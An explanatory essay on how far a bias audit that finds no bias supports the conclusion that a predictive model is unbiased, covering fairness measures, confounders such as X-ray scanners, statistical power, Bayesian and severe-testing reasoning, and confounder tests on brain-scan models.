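# What a bias audit shows when it finds no bias

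## What a bias audit measures

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a hospital patient will get worse, a borrower will repay, or a defendant will be arrested again. A bias audit is a planned check of such a model's outputs for bias, by the model's maker or by an outsider. In a targeted audit, the auditors check only variables, groups and measures that they named in advance. If they report finding no bias, the audit is clean. How useful a clean audit is depends on what the auditors measured, and "bias" is so loosely defined that two careful teams can measure quite different things.

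Most models of this kind produce a score, often a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the outcome is more likely. To turn the score into a yes or no, someone picks a threshold, and the model flags everyone above it. A lower threshold catches more of the people who have the outcome but also raises more false alarms, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes. Some models report a present fact, such as a fracture on an X-ray, and each of their answers is right or wrong. Forecasts are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a 0.7 risk of reoffending, which can be accurate if seven in ten people with that score reoffend, whatever any one of them does. An audit therefore has to look at the results for many people together.

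### Who audits, and with what data

American hospitals do much of their bias checking themselves. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of the hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of those, 74% had evaluated at least some of their models for bias and 57% had evaluated all or most; another 21% did not know. Several bodies usually shared responsibility, most often a special committee or department heads. These are the hospitals' own answers, and a "yes" can mean anything from a quick comparison of averages to a full study.

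Outsiders also audit models, sometimes only after they are in wide use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors could not judge its error rate from seeing alerts one patient at a time. The same review covers an audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that picks patients for extra care. In data on 49,618 patients, 6,079 of them Black, they found that the algorithm used past health spending as a proxy (a stand-in measure) for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm picked too few Black patients.

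For audits like these, an auditor needs to be able to give the model cases and see its predictions. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) calls this query access. It does not require seeing the model's code or training data. The auditor also needs to know each person's group and, for most measures, the true outcome. The model's maker may already have all of this, but an outsider may have to run a survey, buy data or pay for each query.

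The outcome column needs the most scrutiny. If Obermeyer's team had made the algorithm's mistake of using spending to measure illness, their audit could have found no bias.

### Three meanings of "biased"

In the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, Birhane (2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover unjust, inaccurate and unequal performance. This reflects how people use the term, but an auditor has to separate these meanings because each requires different evidence.

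Bias can mean that a model gives groups different results or is wrong about some groups more often than others. Most of the statistical measures below capture this kind of bias, which is close to what American lawyers call disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

A second meaning of bias is reliance on a factor that should not count. The factor may be a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age by which people should not be disadvantaged. The related legal concept is disparate treatment, which *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) describes as treating someone less favorably than people in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. The factor can also be morally neutral, like the make of an X-ray machine. Deleting a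 protected attribute from the inputs does not rule out reliance on it, since other inputs may reveal it.

These two kinds of bias can occur separately. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the effects cancel and the groups are selected at equal rates. An auditor who compared only those rates would find no bias. Conversely, a model that relies on the make of the X-ray machine might serve every group equally badly. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the prediction, the true outcome and the group. They proved that models with different internal dependencies, which people might judge quite differently, can look identical to every oblivious test. Most comparisons of error rates are oblivious, so they can reveal a gap between groups but cannot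 establish what the model was relying on.

Statisticians use "bias" in a third sense, to mean a systematic error in an estimate. Bathroom scales that always read a kilogram heavy are biased in this sense, and averaging many readings does not remove the error as it would if the readings varied randomly around the right weight. In an audit, the estimate is the auditor's figure for the gap between groups. Singh and colleagues warn that this figure can be wrong if some kinds of people decline to take part, or if the auditor records the outcome differently from the way the model's users do. An auditor can therefore report a gap for a model that treats groups alike, or little or no gap for a model that does not, and a larger sample collected in the same way will not correct the error.

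### Measures of a difference between groups

Suppose that a model flags patients as likely to be ill. Every patient then falls into one of four cells.

| | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The auditor fills in one such table for each group and compares them. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds if the model flags the same share of each group. That share is (TP + FP) divided by the number of people in the group. The calculation doesn't require knowing who was ill, so it is easy to do but a weak guide in medicine. Hardt and colleagues point out that a model can pass by choosing well in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it flags the same share of both. A model that makes no errors fails whenever illness is more common in one group.

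Equalized odds, the measure they proposed instead, takes into account whether each person is actually ill. It requires two rates to match across groups. The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of ill people whom the model flags; the model misses the rest. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of healthy people flagged by mistake. Where a flag brings help, as it often does in a hospital, patients have most reason to care about the true positive rate.

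A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, the same share is ill in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version in which that share must also equal the score, so about 30% of patients who score 0.3 are ill. When the model gives only a yes or no, the nearest equivalent is positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are really ill, calculated from the table as TP / (TP + FP). If this value is the same in each group, the model has predictive parity.

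These measures generally cannot all hold when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, so "unbiased" always needs a definition. For example, if a model flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in each of two groups, it satisfies equalized odds. But if 5% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill, the model flags 14% of the first and 18% of the second, which breaks demographic parity. A flag also means something different in each group, since 32% of the people flagged in the first are ill, against 50% in the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the general rule from the cells of the table. With *p* for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR. If PPV and TPR are equal across groups but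 *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Calibrated scores can have the same average among the ill in both groups, and the same average among the healthy in both, only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

This conflict had already caused a public dispute in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims were right. In the Florida data that Chouldechova reanalyzed, covering 6,150 defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white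 defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart an imperfect score could not meet both standards. An auditor who had chosen Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, in advance would have reported no bias in the same scores.

### Confounders

A model often comes to rely on an improper factor through a confounder, a variable related to both the model's inputs and the outcome. The model may use the confounder in place of what it should be judging.

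A hip fracture is visible in an X-ray image, and a model should detect it from those visible signs. But each scanner also leaves its own traces in the pixels, and these can be correlated with fractures even though the scanner doesn't cause fractures. For example, if staff send patients who have had a bad fall to one particular machine, images from that machine will show fractures more often, and a model can then score well by recognizing the machine.

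*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, only 572 of which showed a fracture. The model reached an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the probability that a random image with a fracture gets a higher score than a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models built on the same images could also identify the scanner, with an AUC of 1.00.

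The researchers then tested the fracture model on sets of images that matched patients with and without fractures on more and more factors. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC, which was 0.76. When they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. Adding hospital procedures, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, lowered it to 0.52, little better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem.

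*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the fracture model as relying on the scanner type. That is slightly too strong, because Badgeley's team balanced the scanner together with many other variables, so their result implicates the whole set rather than the scanner specifically. Not every fracture model behaves this way. When the team ran a similar test on an Australian model, with fewer variables available for matching, its AUC stayed at 0.99.

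### A hospital audit with a clean result

In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital uses a model to flag patients who have a certain illness, and its staff audit the model on the records of 10,000 patients. Of these patients, 9,500 belong to a larger group and 500 to a smaller one. In each group 4% are ill, so the larger group has 380 ill patients and the smaller has 20.

The model actually misses 10% of ill patients in the larger group and 20% in the smaller, so its true positive rates are 90% and 80%. It is twice as likely to miss an ill patient from the smaller group. This is bias in the first sense, a difference in error rates between groups. Because the base rates are equal, the mathematical constraint that applied to COMPAS does not explain the difference.

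The choice of measure matters. If the model raises false alarms at the same rate in both groups, demographic parity nearly holds: the shares of patients it flags differ by only 0.4 percentage points, because so few patients are ill. The staff make a better choice and compare true positive rates, where the real gap is ten points. But the smaller group contains only 20 ill patients, too few for a standard significance test to reliably detect that gap, and the staff report "no significant difference".

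## The argument from "no bias found" to "no bias"

The staff reported "no significant difference" in one set of records. The hospital's managers will probably conclude that the model itself treats both groups alike, but that conclusion requires five more premises, which nobody has stated. The full argument follows, with a sentence on what would make each unstated premise false.

1. The auditors looked for bias and found none.
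2. If the model had a bias of the kind they looked for, they would probably have found it. This is false if they had too few cases, or if their method cannot pick up that kind of bias.
3. Their list of variables and groups covers every way in which the model could be biased. This is false if the model relies on something that nobody listed, such as the make of a scanner.
4. Their measure and the recorded outcome capture what matters. This is false if they compared the wrong rates, or if the outcome column is itself skewed, as health spending is when it stands in for illness.
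5. Their data resemble the cases that the model will meet. This is false if the records leave out some kinds of people, or if the hospital's patients change.
6. The model they audited is the one in use. This is false if the maker has updated the model since, or if the hospital now runs it with a different threshold.
7. Therefore, the model in use is not biased.

The hospital's staff have established only the first line. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this kind of reasoning a linked argument, which falls like a tower of stones if any one stone gives way. Even if each of the five hidden premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

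### Three readings of a clean result

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a clean result. There may be no disparity, the auditors may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to show anything. The printed output is identical in all three cases, so it can't show whether the argument's premises hold.

They demonstrated this on simulated patients, where they could plant a disparity and see whether their own audit software found it. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and repeated this three times, for a total of 48 runs. One part of the software looks for the source of a disparity by changing the columns that might act as proxies for belonging to a disadvantaged group and measuring how far the model's predictions move. When the researchers gave it the right columns, it classified all 144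 test cases correctly, including those with no planted disparity.

Then they gave it unrelated columns. All 48 runs now contained a disparity that came from the model. The software reported "no material disparity" in 36 of them and wrongly attributed the disparity to errors in the recorded outcomes in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that the columns were wrong. The 12 misattributions are arguably worse than the 36 clean results, because they would lead investigators to correct the records and leave the model unchanged.

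Roy and colleagues ran into the group-size problem when they compared age groups. They measured the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, and used the larger of the two. Between the age groups that differed most, this gap averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group contained so few ill patients that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The gap between the sexes averaged 3 points and was never significant either. A report that listed only significant differences would therefore show none for age or sex, even though the data don't rule out a large gap by age.

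These figures show that such failures can happen without anyone noticing, whether the patients are real or simulated. They don't measure how common the failures are in real hospitals, because the patients here were simulated.

### Other ways for the premises to fail

An audit can miss a bias it set out to find even when none of the groups is small. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) examines the partial dependence plot, a popular tool that shows how a model's average prediction changes as one of its inputs changes. The tool works only for variables that the model takes as inputs. If a hiring model never receives an applicant's gender but uses other facts that reveal it, auditors cannot draw a plot for gender, and the plots for the other inputs may not expose the problem. Auditors who use this tool to check for gender bias can therefore miss it, however many records they have.

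The data may also be unrepresentative before any auditor sees them. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers, with 63% of one gender group applying for a job and only 23% of the other. An auditor who has only the applicants' records has an unrepresentative sample of job seekers. If the auditor doesn't know how that sample came about, they can miss unfairness that arose at that earlier stage.

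The right measure depends on how people use the score. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the hospital. Doctors read the score as a probability, and it can influence who gets an intensive care bed and what they tell a family about the patient's chances. If the model overestimates risk for one group, it can do harm even if it ranks patients within that group perfectly. An auditor who checked only the ranking, by comparing AUC between groups, would report no bias.

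Even an audit required by law can leave several premises open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, examine New York City's Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's rules require auditors to compare results only by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, so a tool can pass without anyone checking how it treats older or disabled applicants. The rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify what that means. Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's missing race or sex, so they have to drop those applicants from the comparison. They are sometimes allowed to use data from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different.

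Cen and Alur also explain that auditors need the actual model because the same training data, and even the same training procedure, can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Inspecting the data or testing a similarly trained model therefore can't replace testing the model that will make the decisions. The same problem arises after an update, since the new version is a different model.

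### Absence of evidence

Medical statisticians have long complained about a similar mistake. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial that finds no significant difference has usually failed to provide evidence of a difference, rather than provided evidence that there is none.

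Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection treatment called sclerotherapy. A calculation reported with the trial suggested that it needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers studied 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included gaps in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

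This lapse was one of many. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from the late 1970s that had found no clear difference. Only 30% of them had enough patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference in effectiveness as large as 50%. Mistakes like this can hide a real benefit. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) given after a heart attack, only five showed a statistically significant benefit. Taken together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognize this because most of the individual results looked negative. A series of small audits that each find no bias could mislead people about a model in the same way.

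Taken literally, though, the slogan is wrong. People who use Bayesian methods, which treat probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in, point out that a failed search is always some evidence of absence if the search was more likely to turn up evidence when the thing was there than when it wasn't. The forum essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains why. The probability of a claim before a search is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result, so if finding a gap would make bias more likely, finding no gap must make it less likely.

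How much a failed search lowers the chance that something is there depends on how good the search was. If you don't see your keys on an empty table, they are almost certainly not there, but failing to see them when you glance into a cluttered garage tells you very little. The essay's example is the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that the lack of one for a particular creature is only very weak evidence that it never lived.

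So the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a good warning about very poor searches, like the one in Altman and Bland's octreotide example, but it doesn't describe thorough ones well.

### How far a clean audit moves the odds

To put the Bayesian reply into numbers, suppose that auditors test 2,000 models, half of which are biased, and that their test has a 5% false alarm rate, meaning that it flags 5% of the unbiased models by chance. Of the 1,000 unbiased models, 950 pass. The number of biased models that pass depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a bias of a stated size if the bias exists. Power depends mainly on how many relevant cases the auditors have and how large a gap they are looking for.

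Power of around 20% is realistic for an audit like the hospital's, with only 20 ill patients in the smaller group. At that level, 800 of the 1,000 biased models pass, so 46% of the 1,750 clean results belong to biased models. The probability that a model was biased was 50% before the audit, so a clean result barely changes it. With 95% power, only 50 biased models pass. They make up 5% of the 1,000 clean results, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model is unbiased.

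In general, let *b* be the probability of bias before the audit, *w* the power and *a* the false alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability of bias is

*b*(1 − *w*) / [*b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)].

If an audit's power equals its false alarm rate, biased and unbiased models pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a model is unbiased. The octreotide trial had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference, and under the usual convention it would also have had a 5% chance of reporting a difference that did not exist. A negative result was therefore 95% likely in either case.

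This assumes that the auditors' list is complete. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 biased models are biased only through variables that nobody listed. The test flags these models no more often than it flags unbiased ones, so 475 of the 500 pass. Of the 500 models with a listed bias, 25 pass because the test has 95% power. The clean results now come from 950 unbiased models and 500 biased ones, so the probability of bias after a clean audit is 34%, although the test is as powerful as before.

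Improving the test hardly helps. Even if it caught every listed bias, the probability of bias after a clean result would still be 33%. Repeating the audit on fresh data with the same list would not help either. Each repetition would remove some of the remaining models with a listed bias, but models with an unlisted bias would pass at the same rate as unbiased models, so the probability of bias would never fall below a third. A clean result even raises the probability of unlisted bias from 25% to 33%, because the auditors have ruled out most of the listed biases.

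The probability of bias after a clean audit also depends on the starting probability, and the even odds used so far were an assumption. This table gives the result for three starting probabilities, all with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Probability of bias before the audit | 20% power | 80% power | 95% power | 95% power, but half of possible biases unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 12% |
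| 50% | 46% | 17% | 5% | 34% |
| 80% | 77% | 46% | 17% | 68% |

The numbered argument therefore has a gap even if all its premises are true. Bias may still be likely even though the test would probably have found it and did not. Someone who was 99% sure that a model was biased should still be 84% sure after a clean result from a test with 95% power. The managers also need a reason to think that bias was not very likely to begin with. The record of similar models could provide one if those models have been checked properly, but often the managers will have to rely on judgment.

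The calculation also simplifies real life by treating bias as either absent or present at one fixed size. A test with 95% power to detect a gap of 20 points may have very little power to detect a gap of five points.

### Whether the claim has passed a real test

Mayo's approach does not use a starting probability. She asks how well a claim has been tested, which can be very different from how probable it is. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. If a method had little chance of finding a flaw, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test", however well the data agree with the claim.

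The hospital's audit does badly by this standard, because a model that missed twice as many ill patients in the smaller group would usually have passed it. But if a test has high power to detect any effect large enough to matter, Mayo counts a non-significant result as evidence that there is no such effect.

She also shows how to find which claims a particular clean result does support. To test the claim that a gap is smaller than some size, she supposes that it is exactly that size and works out how often the auditors would then have seen a larger gap than the one they saw. If this would have happened nearly always, the claim has passed a severe test.

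Suppose the hospital's model caught 17 of the 20 ill patients in the smaller group, or 85%, and, for simplicity, that the larger group's 90% is exactly right. If the true gap were 10 points, the model would catch fewer than 17 of the 20 about 59% of the time, so this is a weak test of the claim that the gap is under 10 points, a claim that is false in this invented case. The model would catch fewer than 17 about 89% of the time if the gap were 20 points, and 98% of the time if it were 30. The staff can therefore be fairly confident that the gap is below 30 points, but they have much less reason to think that it is below 10.

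Mayo's work also bears on the auditors' list. She warns against treating a claim as well supported because it did better than one alternative when there are others that nobody has considered. Seeing a white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly tests the claim that 90% of swans are white, because every other percentage above zero is still possible. Similarly, an audit can favor "no bias" over "bias by race or sex" without testing it against the other biases that would make it false. Mayo is criticizing Bayes factor tests, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, not Bayesian reasoning in general. The calculation above avoids the problem by giving unlisted biases a share of the probability from the start.

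Mayo gives an example of strong evidence that an error is absent. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. She has also checked that each scale registers three extra pounds when she holds three one-pound books. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the scales worked for the books but all went wrong in the same way for her. These results support one another, so the conclusion can be more reliable than any single reading.

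Auditors can test their method by planting a bias of known size in test data and checking that the method finds it, as Roy and colleagues did. If it does, finding no bias in the real model is stronger evidence that there is none, but only for the kind of bias the auditors planted. Roy and colleagues' software found every planted disparity when it had the right columns and none when it had the wrong ones.

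Mayo and the Bayesians agree that a clean result from a weak test provides little evidence, but they can describe the same case differently. If a model has only a 10% chance of being biased, because its maker has a good record, a clean audit with 20% power lowers that chance to 9%. A Bayesian can fairly say that the model is probably unbiased, while Mayo would say that the audit has hardly tested it. A hospital deciding whether to use the model should take the good record into account. But anyone who wants to know what the audit added should side with Mayo, because nearly all of the confidence that the model is unbiased was there before the audit.

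### Whether any assurance could meet this standard

A model's maker could object that this standard is impossible to meet. Countless variables might bias a model, so nobody can show that a list covers them all. If a clean audit counts only when the list is complete, then no clean audit counts, and a company that tests its model carefully is no better off than one that doesn't test it.

The objection is correct that no audit can prove a model free of every bias, but a narrower conclusion can still be worth having. Auditors can conclude, for example, that in this version of the model, for patients like those in their records, the true positive rates of two groups differ by less than 10 points. This claim doesn't require a complete list of possible biases, and readers can see where it stops applying because it specifies the measure, the patients and the version of the model. The auditors still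 have to show that their records are accurate and that they would probably have found a larger gap, and they can do both with enough good data.

In the earlier example, where half of the possible biases were unlisted, a clean audit with 95% power left a 34% chance of some bias. But the chance of a *listed* bias fell from 25% to under 2%, so a company that ran this audit would have learned something important about its model.

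How much a clean audit should count also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data overturn it, to a presumption in law. The burden falls on whoever disputes the presumption. If the presumption is that a model is unbiased, a small audit favors the maker, because auditors with fewer cases are less likely to overturn it. A regulator could reverse the burden and have the maker show that the gap is smaller than an agreed limit, which is the purpose of an equivalence test. A small audit would then count against the maker, because having fewer cases would make this harder to show.

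Bounded claims do have drawbacks. Managers who want to know whether a model is safe to use will be tempted to read the narrow conclusion as the broad one, and careful wording does not help a patient whom the model misses because of an unlisted variable. The broad conclusion depends mostly on how much of the possible bias lies outside the list. If that share were a tenth instead of a half, the same clean audit would leave a 13% chance of bias instead of 34%. The auditors can reduce the share only by finding out what else the model could be using and testing for it, not by collecting more records of the same kind.

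## Testing for a confounder that has been named

Auditors who suspect that a model relies on a particular variable can test for this directly if their records include that variable. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) describes the partial confounder test, which needs only the true outcome, the model's prediction and the value of the suspected confounder for each person. The auditors don't have to retrain the model.

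### Why a plain correlation is the wrong test

Predictions often should be correlated with the confounder, so checking for that correlation is a poor test. If illness is more common in old age, even a perfect model fails it, just as it would fail demographic parity. Spisak points out that when the outcome is related to the confounder, a model that doesn't use the confounder at all can still make predictions that are related to it.

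The auditors therefore have to compare people who have the same true outcome. They check whether older patients get higher scores than younger ones among the ill, and again among the healthy. Spisak's null hypothesis is that the prediction ŷ is independent of the confounder *c* given the outcome *y*:

P(ŷ, *c* | *y*) = P(ŷ | *y*) × P(*c* | *y*).

In other words, if you already know someone's true outcome, learning their age tells you nothing more about what the model predicted for them.

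Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds in this form, with a protected attribute in place of the confounder. The math is the same whether the third column holds a patient's race or the make of a scanner, so a test for one works for the other. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) reports a test of this kind on models that forecast reoffending, with race as the named variable. The test compares the true positive rates of Black and white people, then their false positive rates. Because making two comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, each had to meet a significance threshold of 2.5% instead of the usual 5%. Every model showed a significant violation.

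A model can also fail Spisak's test without doing anything obviously wrong, a weakness the test inherits from equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a loan score that is just the applicant's income. If income alone determines who repays, and incomes differ by race, the score violates equalized odds for race. Like any oblivious test, Spisak's may be unable to tell this score from one that directly uses a stand-in for race. A significant result therefore shows that the predictions depend on the variable, but someone still has to judge whether that dependence is improper.

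### How the partial confounder test works

With a yes-or-no outcome, auditors can use a simple method that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a local permutation test. They shuffle ages among the ill patients and, separately, among the healthy patients, and repeat this many times. Shuffling breaks any link between age and prediction within each group but doesn't change either group's average age. If the link in the real data is stronger than in nearly all the shuffled versions, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

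This doesn't work when the outcome is a finely measured number, because hardly any two people share the same value. Spisak's test handles such outcomes in four steps.

1. Model the confounder from the outcome. The program fits a smooth curve that predicts age, for example, from the outcome, and measures how widely the real ages scatter around it. For a confounder with categories, such as the scanner, it uses a form of logistic regression instead.
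2. Draw shuffled copies of the confounder column. The program repeatedly picks pairs of people and decides at random whether to swap their ages, favoring swaps that leave both with a plausible age for their outcome.
3. Measure the link between the predictions and the confounder, in the real data and in each copy. The measure is R², the share of the variation in one column that the other accounts for.
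4. Calculate the P value, which is the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as the real one.

In the second step, the program may swap two people's ages. Suppose the curve gives an expected age of 30 for Ana's outcome and 50 for Ben's, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Ana is 35 and Ben is 45, so each is 5 years from the expected age. After a swap, each would be 15 years away. The odds of a swap are the probability of the swapped ages divided by that of the original ages, here about 0.14 to 1, so the program makes the swap about 12% of the time. If Ana and Ben had the same expected age, it would do so half the time. After many swaps, a copy of the ages keeps its relation to the outcome but has no other link to the predictions.

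Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced this way of shuffling in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*. Spisak replaced their straight line with a curve because the line produced too many false alarms when the real relationship was curved.

Spisak also proposes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the true outcome given the confounder. That would mean that the model has learned nothing about the outcome except what can be inferred from the confounder. A significant result is good news in this test, since it means that the confounder doesn't fully explain the relationship between the predictions and the outcome.

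### Results on brain scans

Spisak applied the partial test to models that make predictions from scans of brain activity. In the Human Connectome Project dataset, a model predicted how well 999 healthy volunteers would do on a reasoning test. In the ABIDE dataset, a model predicted which of 866 people had an autism diagnosis. The table gives the P values before and after two standard corrections. Feature regression subtracts the part of each brain measure that the confounder predicts, and COMBAT is meant to remove differences between batches of data.

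| Suspected confounder | No correction | Feature regression | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan batch (reasoning) | below 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Age (reasoning) | below 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Imaging center (autism) | below 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Head motion (autism) | below 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Without correction, all four confounders affected the predictions. The reasoning model gave higher scores to people scanned later in the project, perhaps because the project attracted different volunteers as it became better known. The autism model was so far off for some centers that, depending on the threshold, it might have classified everyone scanned at Carnegie Mellon University as not autistic.

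According to the abstract, standard corrections may fail "in several cases", but only one of the eight corrected models still failed the test: the autism model after COMBAT had adjusted for imaging center. Even that failure may be due to chance. Its P value was 0.009, and if all eight corrections had worked and the tests were independent, there would be a 7% chance of at least one P value that low.

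The age results show why the plain correlation is misleading. After COMBAT, the reasoning model's predictions still correlated significantly with age (P = 0.048), and an auditor who stopped there would have reported bias. But the partial test gave P = 0.16, so the link between age and reasoning scores could explain the remaining correlation.

*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, has since used both tests. The researchers trained models on 4,677 brain measures from 28,088 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict seven sleep traits, including insomnia and snoring. The models did poorly, with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The partial test showed that age and sex partly drove the best models' predictions for every trait except chronotype (being a morning or an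 evening person). For chronotype, the researchers rightly wrote only that they had no evidence of such an effect.

The full test indicated that age and sex did not fully account for any model's predictions. But models trained on age and sex alone did about as well for most traits as the models that used brain scans. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, which used the same tests to check for an effect of head size, treats a significant full test as a sign that the brain measures "still hold significant predictive strengths". But as the sleep study shows, a brain measure can add something that is statistically detectable in a large sample yet too small to be useful.

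The sleep study shows that in a large sample, a brain measure can add something statistically detectable but too small to be useful.

### What a non-significant result supports

Suppose the hospital's staff run the partial test for age and get a P value of 0.4. This means that, with this many records, the test detected no dependence of the model's predictions on recorded age beyond what the recorded outcome explains. The result doesn't show that the model ignores age or that it is unbiased, because age may matter only in combination with another variable, and the recorded outcome may itself be biased.

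A negative result can rule out weaker confounders when the sample is larger. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the test detected a confounder that contributed about 4% of the variation in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the confounder had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. With 50 people, the test detected a confounder of that size as little as 50% of the time.

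Spisak concludes that any bias left in the corrected reasoning models is most probably negligible, because the test is so powerful with 999 people. The simulations support a limit of roughly 4% on that bias. But the models' predictions shared only about 12% of their variation with the volunteers' real scores, so a confounder that contributed 3% or 4% might not be negligible.

The choice of R² matters too, because R² summarizes the link in a single number for ill and healthy people together. Suppose a model catches 90% of ill men but only 80% of ill women, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy men but 20% of healthy women. Both error rates are worse for women. But if half of each sex is ill, the model flags 50% of the men and 50% of the women, so R² is zero. Nearly every shuffled copy will have a larger R² by chance, and the P value will be close to 1. Testing the ill and the healthy separately,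 as the study of reoffending did, would reveal both gaps.

A P value near 1 is therefore not especially reassuring. In the brain data, the P value for scan batch was 1.0 after feature regression. Batch was related to the volunteers' real reasoning scores, so an unbiased model's predictions should have been slightly related to batch too. They were not, so the correction may have removed too much.

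*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same kind of cancellation in another popular test. In its simulated data, two variables are positively related at some values of a third variable and negatively related at others, so the relationship averages to zero. A test that relies on the average cannot detect this, however many records it has. Tests that look at each range of the third variable separately can, but the paper found that tuning a test to be more sensitive in this way can also produce more false alarms.

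### Why no test works for all data

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that any such test is limited when the outcome is continuous, like a blood pressure reading. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% no matter what the data are like, it will detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however large the sample is. A clean result from that test would be worthless, for the same reason as the negative result of the octreotide trial.

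He and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose that the prediction and the confounder are each random noise plus the thirtieth decimal digit of the outcome. They will look strongly related to each other, and the outcome will look irrelevant to both. Yet the null hypothesis is true, because anyone who knew the outcome to 30 decimal places would learn nothing more about the prediction from the confounder. A test that avoids a false alarm here will also miss a real dependence that looks the same. Shah and Peters showed that for every real dependence, there is a case like this one that looks the same but where the null hypothesis is true.

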